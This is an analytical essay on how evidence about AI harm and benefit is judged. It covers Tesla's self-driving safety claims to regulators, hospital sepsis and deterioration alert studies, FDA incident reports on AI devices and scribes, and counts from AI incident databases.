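The senators' letter asks NHTSA to close this gap by making companies report miles driven, road types and the number of vehicles in use. The agency's crash-reporting order requires none of these. The letter also asks why the agency lets Tesla redact the details of its crashes, and whether anyone there has evaluated Tesla's claims of seven and ten times. NHTSA had referred Reuters' questions about Tesla's claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

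### The evidence for European regulators

Tesla's European file also reports no collisions "due to" FSD's performance in 793,000 miles of FSD driving across eight European countries. At the North American rate for manual driving, that distance would produce an average of 0.4 major collisions, so there would be a 67 percent chance of seeing none even if FSD had no effect. The phrase "due to" also excludes any collision that Tesla blamed on something else.

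Tesla had too few miles in Europe to compare crash rates, so it compared surrogates such as hard braking, honking and indicator use. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) carries a Reuters report in which seven traffic-safety researchers criticised this work. They considered honking and indicator use poor guides to crash risk, and hard braking better but still limited. Tesla's own engineers drove the FSD cars, while ordinary owners drove the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the software from that of trained drivers. All seven said the study provides no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. Their objection about mileage doesn't apply to the North American data, but that data has a different problem, because drivers choose when to use the system.

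Tesla also tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities. FSD passed 98.9 percent of 6,974 roundabout tests, with no event that Tesla considered safety-critical. It failed about 77 times, or in roughly one of 90 tests, which is a good reason to keep a driver watching.

Some officials formed favourable opinions from test drives. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) quotes a Danish regulator who wrote that the cars "did perform very well" in Copenhagen's rush hour. Unlike a labeler's clip, a test drive can show that the system handles heavy traffic, but an hour of driving is far too short to reveal a failure that occurs once every 50,000 miles.

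The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026. Tesla says RDW spent several months helping to audit its North American crash data, which would be a more serious check than any test drive. RDW's general manager told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively," but the agency has not released the research behind its decision.

In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut how far the system may exceed the speed limit from 50 percent to 10 percent, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reports that Italy's endorsement later that month brought the number of supportive EU countries to 12 of 27, three short of what Tesla needs. The member states may vote on 15 December on the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving, according to the European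 Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

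## Hospital alerts for sepsis and deteriorating patients

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills about 11 million people a year worldwide, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024). Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they start, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour of delay was associated with 4 percent higher mortality. Early sepsis is easy to mistake for a milder illness, so many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and warns staff. Other systems predict deterioration of any kind, such as a cardiac arrest on an ordinary ward.

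An alert can save a life only if several steps succeed. A model uses vital signs, test results and notes to keep updating a risk score. When the score crosses a threshold, a nurse or doctor gets a message. That person has to see it, believe it, and examine the patient or call somebody who can. Treatment then has to start sooner than it otherwise would have, and the earlier start has to change the patient's outcome.

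Suppose an alert flags 80 of 100 patients with sepsis. Doctors are already treating 60 of them, and nurses act on half of the other 20 alerts, so ten patients get treatment sooner. If treatment starts two hours sooner, and each hour really does reduce mortality by 4 percent, those ten patients' risk of death might fall from 10 percent to 9.2 percent. The alert would save fewer than one life per 1,000 patients with sepsis, even though it caught 80 percent of cases.

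Most research on these alerts doesn't measure how they affect patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts, and only three measured this. The table shows four well-known studies, starting with one that tested only accuracy and ending with a randomised trial.

| System and year of study | What the researchers compared | Size | Result (95% range) |
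|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, 2021 | The model's scores with patients' actual diagnoses | 38,455 hospitalisations | AUC 0.63 (about 0.62 to 0.64) |
| TREWS, 2022 | Patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours with the rest | 6,877 patients with sepsis | Death rate 3.3 points lower (1.7 to 5.1) |
| COMPOSER, 2024 | Two emergency departments before and after | 6,217 patients with sepsis | Death rate 1.9 points lower (0.3 to 3.5) |
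| CONCERN, 2025 | 74 hospital units, some randomly assigned to have the alert | 60,893 admissions | Risk of death 36% lower (22% to 47%) |

### Alerts that tell doctors what they already know

Epic sells record-keeping software to hospitals, and hundreds of them use its sepsis model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version on their own patients. The AUC (area under the curve) in the table is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

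According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did not flag 83 percent of the patients without sepsis. Together, these figures imply that about 2,500 of the hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model caught about 830 of those and missed about 1,700, while raising false alarms in about 6,100 others.

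The model was also less accurate when it used earlier data. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that it identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases, but in only 63 percent when it used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53 percent when it used data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably AUCs, since the same article says the model missed two thirds of cases. If so, 53 percent is barely better than chance. Doctors order blood cultures because they suspect an infection, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion. Its alerts are then of little use to them.

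Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, a large improvement. Most alerts were still false, because sepsis is uncommon. If 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a model that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 15 percent of the others will produce 24 true alerts and about 146 false ones.

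A sepsis alert with poor accuracy may still help patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial among 598 emergency patients with sepsis at one hospital, apparently using Epic's original score. The alert also went to a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the other group. They spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The pharmacist may have mattered more than the score, but the trial can't separate their effects.

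### Patients whose alerts got a quick answer

Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which alerts clinicians to possible sepsis. Clinicians confirm or dismiss each alert. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and flagged 6,877 with sepsis before they received antibiotics. Among these 6,877 patients, those whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours were 18.7 percent less likely to die than the others (range 9.4 to 27.0 percent), after adjustment for differences between the groups.

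Every patient in this comparison had the alert, so the study estimates the benefit of answering it quickly, not of installing TREWS. The study did not randomize how quickly staff answered. Wards with enough nurses probably answer alerts sooner and also give better care in other ways. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* mentions this possibility, and study co-author Roy Adams told the site that the team had tried to control for as many factors as it could. Doctors may also confirm textbook cases quickly and hesitate over patients with several other illnesses, who are more likely to die regardless of the software. If staff instead hurry to the patients who look sickest, the study could underestimate the benefit of a quick answer.

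Later accounts overstate how certain the finding is. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, for example, describes the study as a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

A ward study published in January 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, has the same weakness in a more severe form. The software flagged 2,906 patients. The researchers put the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours in the "AI-guided" group and the rest in the "usual care" group. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06 percent of the first group and 2.07 percent of the second, or about 15 patients and 31. But a patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert, before staff have reassessed or treated them, falls into the usual-care group by definition, and about 16 such patients would account for the whole difference.

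*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a better test of this kind of alert, a planned stepped rollout in random order at several South Korean hospitals. The first author works for VUNO, a medical AI company.

### Before and after in San Diego

COMPOSER sends its sepsis alerts to nurses, who decide whether to call a doctor. Boussina and colleagues, who developed it, studied its introduction in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego in December 2022. They used records from the previous 705 days to predict the death rate over the next 145 days without COMPOSER. They predicted that 11.4 percent of patients with sepsis would die, but 9.5 percent did, which they estimate meant 22 additional survivors.

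Before the launch the death rate was 10.3 percent, so the recorded fall was only 0.8 points, which chance could easily produce (p is about 0.4). The other 1.1 points come from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The prediction adjusted for season and for how ill patients were, and a rise in winter is plausible. But the earlier winters in the data were 2021 and 2022, when COVID-19 was killing many more hospital patients. A model trained on those winters may have predicted too many deaths for the next one.

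The number of patients with sepsis also rose, from 7.2 a day before the launch to 7.9 a day afterwards, while sepsis deaths stayed at about 0.75 a day. Researchers usually identify sepsis in records partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts more orders can add milder cases and lower the death rate without saving anyone. The evidence for such a detection effect is mixed, because patients' organ damage and blood tests at the onset of sepsis were almost the same in both periods, and winter alone could have brought more patients.

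The improvements in care look too small to explain the drop in deaths. Hospitals measure sepsis care by a "bundle" of steps, including prompt antibiotics, fluids and blood tests. About five more patients in every 100 received the full bundle than the model predicted, and about two fewer died. At a death rate of 11 percent, about half a death would be expected among those five patients, so the bundle could not have prevented two. Faster treatment within the bundle's time limits may have helped. Other changes in care may have helped too, although Boussina and colleagues say they had no other improvement programme under way.

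They suggest that nurses' calls to doctors explain the benefit, because antibiotics came much sooner when the nurse chose "Will Notify MD Immediately". In their example, an 80-year-old man would wait 7.7 hours for antibiotics after that response and 14.5 hours after "No Infection Suspected". But a nurse is more likely to call the doctor about a patient who is obviously infected, and doctors would treat that patient sooner anyway. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

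A comparison group would have helped with most of these doubts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian study that had one. It tested CHARTwatch, an alert for deteriorating patients. Deaths outside palliative care fell by 26 percent on the general medicine wards that got the alert. The reduction was 21 percent when measured against the change on specialist wards without it, with an uncertainty range from 50 percent lower to 24 percent higher. The estimate changed little, but the comparison wards added enough uncertainty that the study could no longer rule out a harmful effect.

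### Randomising hospital units

CONCERN calculates an hourly risk score from nurses' behaviour. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check more often and at unusual times, and write more notes. Epic's model drew criticism for detecting clinicians' suspicions. CONCERN does so deliberately, but it shows the score to the whole team, including doctors who may not know that the night nurse has checked a patient six times.

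NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55 percent of patients died in units with the score and 0.95 percent in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Based on the group sizes in Patient Safety Solutions, those rates equal about 182 deaths among 33,024 admissions and 265 among 27,869. Liu's summary for doctors gives an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.64 (range 0.53 to 0.78). The hazard ratio compares the two groups' risk of death at any given moment of the stay.

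Random assignment makes this trial much stronger evidence than the San Diego study, but with only 74 units in two health systems, chance differences between units could still have affected the result. Staff knew which units had the score, according to Veeva's *CONCERN Clinical Decision Support CDS System*. Knowing this could have made them more attentive, though it could hardly have affected the count of deaths. The trial excluded emergency departments, cancer wards, maternity units and children's wards.

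Patients in units with the score were 24.9 percent more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care at any given moment. *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, from CU Anschutz, the university of one of the investigators, attributes this to timely escalation of care. Yet the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed such transfers among the bad outcomes the system was meant to reduce. The university's explanation is plausible because there were also fewer deaths in units with the score, but the university offered it after the result was known.

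Researchers have also counted the opposite change, a drop in escalations, as a success. A review by Kosmidis and colleagues describes a study of 963 patients whose scores on another Epic model fell just above or below the alert threshold. Nurses and doctors met to discuss the patients above it, and those patients had a rate of escalation 10.4 points lower. The review lists this among the favourable effects. A transfer to intensive care can mean that a patient got worse or that staff acted in time, so researchers can't tell from transfers alone which alert worked.

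The extra transfers may also have biased the comparison. If units with the score sent more patients to intensive care, patients from the other units may have waited longer for a bed, and any resulting deaths would have made CONCERN look better than it was. Nothing published about the trial shows that this happened, but Liu advises hospitals to expand their intensive care capacity before they adopt such a system.

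CU Anschutz reported that hospital stays in the trial were 11.2 percent shorter, but the investigators published a correction in 2026 that lowered the figure to about 4 percent (range 1 to 7 percent). The university also quotes an investigator, David Albers, as saying that 12 percent more people left the hospital alive. That is impossible, because more than 99 percent of patients survived in both groups. He may have meant that patients went home alive at a faster rate.

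### Trials with no clear benefit

*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected figure, which combines the results of randomised trials. With alerts based on predictive models, the odds of death were 22 percent higher than with standard care, with a range from 39 percent lower to 131 percent higher. Neither these alerts nor those based on simple fixed rules, such as a pulse above a set limit, had a clear effect, and the analysis didn't show which kind was better. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in all these comparisons as very low and warn against concluding that the alerts don't work.

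The 22 percent figure is a poor guide to the effect of AI. It appears to rest on two trials. CONCERN was not one of them because it mixed ordinary wards with intensive care. One was CoMET, published in 2026, which showed staff a risk display for some beds and not others. Clinicians preferred to move patients they thought were sicker into the beds with the display. More deaths would then occur in those beds even if the display helped, so this preference may have made the display look harmful.

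Kosmidis and colleagues report a trial of an alert for septic shock in four children's emergency departments. The software ran at every site, and the sites began showing its alerts to staff in random order. Across 1,331 visits, children received early sepsis treatment in 39.0 percent of visits with visible alerts and 38.9 percent of visits with hidden ones. Shock and the time to antibiotics did not change materially either. There was already concern about sepsis in all these children, so the alert may have had little to add. The trial doesn't show how the alert would perform for children nobody was worried about.

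Even an alert that speeds up treatment may save too little time to affect deaths. In a randomised trial of 574 sepsis patients at a Thai hospital, 68.4 percent received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with 60.1 percent without it (p = 0.04). The median wait was 46 minutes with the alert and 50 without. If an hour's delay raises mortality by 4 percent, saving four minutes would lower it by about 0.3 percent, which no trial of that size could detect.

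### What clinicians say about the alerts

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS in their daily work at a 285-bed community hospital. The interviews took place between October 2018 and April 2019. The clinicians tended to describe TREWS as a partner rather than a replacement for their own judgment, and they came to trust it through experience. The hospital had previously used a rule-based pop-up alert, which may have made TREWS look better by comparison. Clinicians who ignored the system were also less likely to be in a sample of daily users. The interviews explain why some clinicians responded to the alerts, but they can't confirm that doing so saved lives.

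Elsewhere, many staff stopped responding to alerts. At one large health system, they acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. People who receive many false alarms often begin to ignore all alarms, a problem known as alert fatigue. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that an earlier automated warning score at Duke's hospitals caused alert fatigue among nurses and did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. Duke introduced a machine-learning replacement in May 2025 after checking its predictions for a year. The check established that the predictions were accurate, but not that patients do better when staff use them.

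Nurses using COMPOSER closed only 5.9 percent of alerts without giving a response. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, few enough to consider individually. COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" when the patient is too unlike those in its training data. Its developers say this cuts false alarms by 75 percent.

Nurses' unions have made broader complaints. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024 and announced that AI "degrades and undermines patient safety". Sixty percent disagreed that they trusted their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI, but a nurse could distrust an employer without having seen AI harm anyone. The union was also campaigning for limits on AI, and nurses who shared its concerns were probably more likely to reply.

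The survey also asked nurses about software that estimates how much care each patient needs. About half said their employer used it, and roughly two thirds of those said its estimates did not match their own. Nurses can observe a mismatch directly, but it doesn't show whether the nurse or the software was right. CONCERN's results give the nurses some support, because its predictions depend on nurses' judgment about which patients to watch. The survey covered staffing software and other tools as well as alerts, so its results can't be compared with the death rates from any one trial.

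### False alarms and patients outside the count

An alert system can lower deaths even if most of its users doubt it. Suppose a hospital gets 1,000 alerts, of which 120 are correct, and nurses act on only 130. If they use their judgment to pick out 60 of the correct ones, some patients will get treatment sooner, even though the nurses are right that nearly nine out of ten alerts are false.

Nurses, like Penda Health's clinical officers, would also have little chance of noticing the benefit. COMPOSER's figures imply that about 140 nurses received its alerts, so even if the alerts saved 22 lives in five months, most of those nurses would not have cared for any of the patients saved. But if users doubt the alerts and stop reading them, the alerts can't help patients, because staff have to provide the treatment.

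Nurses do notice the work that false alarms create. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly 6,100 false alarms in the Michigan data would have taken staff about 1,000 hours. Other patients may suffer if a nurse leaves them in pain or misses their falling blood pressure while checking on someone who is well. False alarms can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics, which cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria.

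The TREWS and COMPOSER studies could not detect most of this harm, because they counted deaths only among patients with sepsis. A patient with a broken hip who died while the nurse was answering a false alarm would not be counted in either study. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the effect on patients without sepsis, including inappropriate antibiotics. CONCERN's death rate covered everyone admitted to the units in the trial, including any deaths caused by distraction there, and it was still lower with the score. The death rate would not measure pain, skipped meals or nurses' exhaustion.

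Hospitals could measure more of these side effects from records they already keep. For example, they could count the antibiotic courses started after an alert in patients who turned out to have no infection. They could also compare how long other patients on the ward waited for pain relief during shifts with many alerts and shifts with few. Busy shifts produce more alerts and longer waits anyway, so the fairest comparison would be with wards where the software runs but staff don't see its alerts.

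## Incident reports as evidence that AI caused harm

Claims that AI made something more dangerous often rest on counts of reports, such as complaints to a regulator, doctors' comments about a product, or news stories collected in a database. People file these reports because something seemed to go wrong, and often nobody checks whether AI was the cause. The counts also rarely come with any measure of how much people used the AI.

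### A surgical navigation system before and after AI

Surgeons who treat blocked sinuses work close to the brain and the arteries that supply it. The TruDi Navigation System shows them where their instruments are inside the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced it had added machine learning to TruDi. According to the company, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

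Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) compares the reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received before and after Acclarent added AI to TruDi. In TruDi's first three years or so, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved the system giving surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

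Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters also cautions that AI's role in these events is unclear. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, was less careful and presented AI as the cause of the increase in malfunctions from eight to 100.

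Because the two periods differ in length, this comparison uses annual rates, which rose ninefold, from about 2.7 reports a year to about 25. The rise is too large to attribute to chance, but several things besides AI could have contributed to it.

The most obvious is the number of TruDi systems in use, which Reuters does not give. Suppose Acclarent sold 40 systems a year from the launch and hospitals kept them all. That gives 180 system-years of use in the first three years and 800 in the next four. Reports would then have risen from 4.4 to 12.5 per 100 system-years, less than threefold. The rise would be even smaller if sales sped up after the company began advertising AI, but closer to ninefold if few hospitals bought the system after 2021.

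Reporting also increased for medical devices in general. File sizes in the FDA's *MDR Data Files* show an average of 1.3 million device records a year from 2018 to 2020 and 2.7 million from 2022 to 2025. Some of that growth must reflect more devices in use, which overlaps with the first explanation. Some may reflect a rule change in 2019, when the FDA ended a programme that had let some manufacturers report events in summaries outside the main database. One event can also produce up to four records if the hospital, distributor, manufacturer and a voluntary reporter each report it. Lawsuits may prompt reports too, and the FDA's list of occupations for people who file reports includes attorneys.

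Other features of the operations may have changed as well. A navigation system tracks instruments with or without AI, so a wrong position on the screen could come from the tracking, a poor match between the scan and the patient's head, or some other change to the software. The two stroke patients also had the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, so the AI was not the only thing their cases had in common.

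None of this rules out the AI as a cause, and a ninefold rise is a good reason to examine it. A trial comparing TruDi with and without the new software would have been far more informative. But the FDA doesn't require manufacturers to test most AI devices on patients before selling them. They can instead cite similar devices that the agency has already authorised, including ones with no AI.

### What the FDA's reports can show

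The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* against using its reports to estimate the rate of adverse events, track changes in that rate, or compare devices. Inferring a change in risk from the TruDi counts means using the reports to track changes in the rate. The FDA explains that many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, nobody has verified whether the device caused the event, and the database does not record how often people use each device.

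Incident reports are useful for deciding what to investigate. If ten surgeons independently describe the same wrong position on the screen, the FDA knows which function to examine first. However, hospitals report a death or injury only if somebody suspects the device. A surgeon who punctures a skull and blames his own hand may file nothing. If he later learns that the device contains AI, he may suspect the software after a similar accident and report it, which would raise the count even if the risk had not changed.

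These limits also apply to reassuring numbers. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. That is roughly one in 9,000 of all device records from those years, and only 115 of the reports mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. Citing these figures as proof that medical AI rarely fails would be as unsound as blaming AI for every TruDi report, because the database doesn't show how many patients the devices treated.

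Recalls allow a rough comparison between AI devices and medical devices in general. Reuters reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale universities linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43 percent came within a year of authorisation, about twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that problems with AI devices come to light early, perhaps because testing before sale was limited. But the 43 percent is a share of recalls, so it does not measure how many devices failed. A company can also recall a device before it has hurt anyone.

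### Doctors' comments on AI note-taking

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. A mistake in the notes can harm the patient weeks later, for example if another doctor relies on them and prescribes the wrong dose.

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched for such mistakes in the comments that doctors at a large American hospital system sent through the scribe's app. The data covered 50,123 appointments between June 2024 and October 2025. Of the 470 doctors who used the scribe, 55 left 467 comments, fewer than one for every 100 appointments. The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings, removed 77 that were unrelated to safety, and grouped the remaining 390 again.

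The largest group, 72 comments, concerned medicines. Doctors reported misspelled drug names, wrong doses and instructions for gradually reducing a drug that were too vague for a patient to follow. Another 59 comments described the scribe leaving out parts of important discussions, such as the risks and benefits of surgery, and 37 were mostly about the scribe confusing who had said what or who was in the room. Some doctors reported that the scribe had invented conditions the patient didn't have.

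Some of the 390 comments don't describe a danger to patients. One group of 34 was mainly about formatting. Another group, which seems to reflect one sleep specialist who commented often, included complaints about missing phone numbers for sleep centres. A single doctor wrote 151 of the original 467 comments, nearly a third, so the totals partly reflect how often a few people commented.

The 72 comments about medicines amount to one for every 700 appointments, but this is not an error rate. Suppose the scribe made a medication error in 2 percent of appointments, or about 1,000 errors in all. If doctors noticed 800 and reported 9 percent of those, they would send 72 comments. They would also send 72 if the scribe made only 100 errors and they noticed 90 and reported 80 percent of those. The number of unnoticed errors would be 200 in the first case and 10 in the second.

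Errors that doctors miss are the most likely to reach a patient, and no doctor comments on an error they missed. A doctor who notices a wrong dose can correct it in seconds without telling anyone. Dai and colleagues therefore warn that a lack of feedback does not imply a lack of safety concerns. The 415 doctors who never commented may have had excellent notes, corrected hundreds of mistakes without reporting them, or signed the notes without reading them closely.

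The study also had no comparison with notes doctors write themselves. In a separate survey of 279 doctors, most of whom used other companies' scribes, some said AI reduced the mistakes they made when typing and listening at the same time. Others described invented diagnoses and examination findings. Both groups could be right about their own notes. Dai and colleagues present the comments as signals that safety problems exist, and say further study is needed to measure the risk.

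### How news stories become incident counts

The best-known public database of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020. It collects reports of cases where AI of any kind allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), volunteers submit mostly news articles, along with some legal filings, academic papers and social media posts, and human editors decide which submissions qualify. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 had come from just 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each, so a year's total could change noticeably if a few enthusiasts joined or left.

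Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite the same figures under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". They add that the counts are severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires them to report only very serious ones.

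The database probably misses most harm, which weakens the argument that harm is accelerating, because a small improvement in recording can then produce a large rise in the count. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass through. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. If 80 percent of incidents get through each stage one year and 86 percent do the next, the share that ends up in the database rises from 26 to 40 percent. The count then rises by 54 percent, almost exactly the rise from 2024 to 2025, with no increase in harm.

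More people also used AI in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly American users of chatbots and similar systems grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Growth in use affects how a rise in incidents should be read, because if incidents rise by 55 percent while use triples, the risk per use roughly halves. The database total can't be turned into a risk per use, however, because no single measure of exposure fits everything it covers. Chatbot users are the wrong denominator for incidents involving self-driving cars or faked videos. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) mentions a fake video of the Ukrainian president surrendering and American prisons using AI to monitor inmates' calls. Our World in Data also notes that the counts for past years keep changing.

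News coverage also determines which harms appear in the database. The database is likely to include a shocking chatbot reply to an American teenager, but probably not a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, even if that system harms far more people.

### What counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger monitor, which uses AI to find and classify news stories in many languages. Stanford HAI gives a six-month average of 326 incidents a month, so the monitor records about as many in five weeks as the AI Incident Database did in all of 2025. The monitor groups stories in four-day windows, so if a newspaper returns to an old case months later, the software may count it as a new incident.

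The monitor also lists "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. The OECD's *Tesla Faces Scrutiny Over Misleading FSD Safety Data in Europe* is an entry about the dispute over the statistics Tesla gave to European regulators. According to its AI-generated explanation, the news story reported no accident or direct harm, but the dispute counts as a hazard because regulators might approve the system based on misleading data and people might later be hurt. The OECD states that entries do not represent its official views.

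When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of its entries were hazards. The combined total is not a count of harm, because it includes an argument about crash statistics as well as actual crashes. A regulator might still reasonably want to know about such disputes.

### Estimating harm per use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate changes in risk from changes in use and reporting. An analyst begins with a narrow question in a fixed form, asking how many harmful events occur in a given period among a defined group with a defined opportunity for harm. The analyst then estimates the events and the exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then expert judgment. If even experts can't narrow the estimate to within a factor of 100, the analyst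 should decline to give one.

The method puts each kind of harm in one of four categories. A harm is "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use is steady or growing, and "mitigating" if use is growing but harm per use is not. When use is shrinking, the harm is "concentrating" if harm per use is rising and "receding" if it is falling. The method estimates frequency and has no separate scale for severity, so an analyst who cares about severity has to build it into the question, for example by counting deaths instead of bad advice.

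The main worked example is about Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The harmful event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
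| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share of these conversations | 60% | 33% |

Entries in the OECD monitor rose almost tenfold, but the 77 entries for 2025 were about only three cases. The estimates in the table's lower rows suggest that the total number of harmful responses rose while the rate per conversation fell, so Mengesha and colleagues classify the harm as "mitigating". They give that category a weight of only 59 percent, with 32 percent for "unclassifiable" and 10 percent for "escalating".

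Even that may be too confident, because the estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's figures. The company reported in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues apply this share to every chatbot in both years, so their estimate of exposure triples only because the number of users does. The estimated fall in harmful responses is based on OpenAI's own tests of its newer models. If the harmful share had stayed at 60 percent throughout 2025, there would have been about 7 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million, and no improvement per conversation. OpenAI also ran those tests on especially challenging conversations, so 60 percent is probably too high for ordinary ones.

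The method still makes these assumptions visible, so other researchers can replace them with better data. It works less well for deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because failed attacks go unreported. They also point out that a full analysis would subtract the harm AI prevented, such as a suicide that a chatbot helped avert, but incident databases don't record those cases.

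### What one investigated incident can prove

Some uses of incident reports don't require knowing how often failures occur. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, compared 874 entries in the AI Incident Database with software developers' concerns to find gaps in what developers knew and did. An entry can help reveal such a gap even if the failure it describes is extremely rare, as long as the failure really happened.

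Establishing that a device caused an event takes an investigation. The FDA says causation is especially hard to show if nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device. Its reports have fields for whether the device was available for examination and whether the manufacturer evaluated it.

An investigation can greatly change how many failures are attributed to an AI device. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one abnormal rhythm that the device had missed. It attributed some of the other reports to problems with displaying data, and had told the FDA that some were caused by "user confusion". It said no patient was harmed. If Medtronic is right, the raw count overstated the number of missed rhythms sixteenfold. But the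 company was investigating its own product, and it declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

The one confirmed miss proves that the monitor can miss an abnormal rhythm, as Medtronic also acknowledges in its product literature. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the AI misses more rhythms than the software it replaced. A confirmed display fault would also matter, because a doctor who can't see a correct alert is no better off than one who never received it. That fault would need a different fix, since retraining the AI would not repair the display.

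To show that TruDi's AI caused an injury, an investigator would need to establish that the system showed a wrong position or path, that the AI produced the error, and that the surgeon relied on it when the instrument hit the artery. If the system stored its data, the investigator could run the data from the same operation through the older software. If the old version showed the instrument in the right place and the new one didn't, the update caused the error in that operation. Investigators can rarely test a counterfactual this directly, but the test would cover only part of it, because the surgeon might still have injured the artery with the correct position on the screen.

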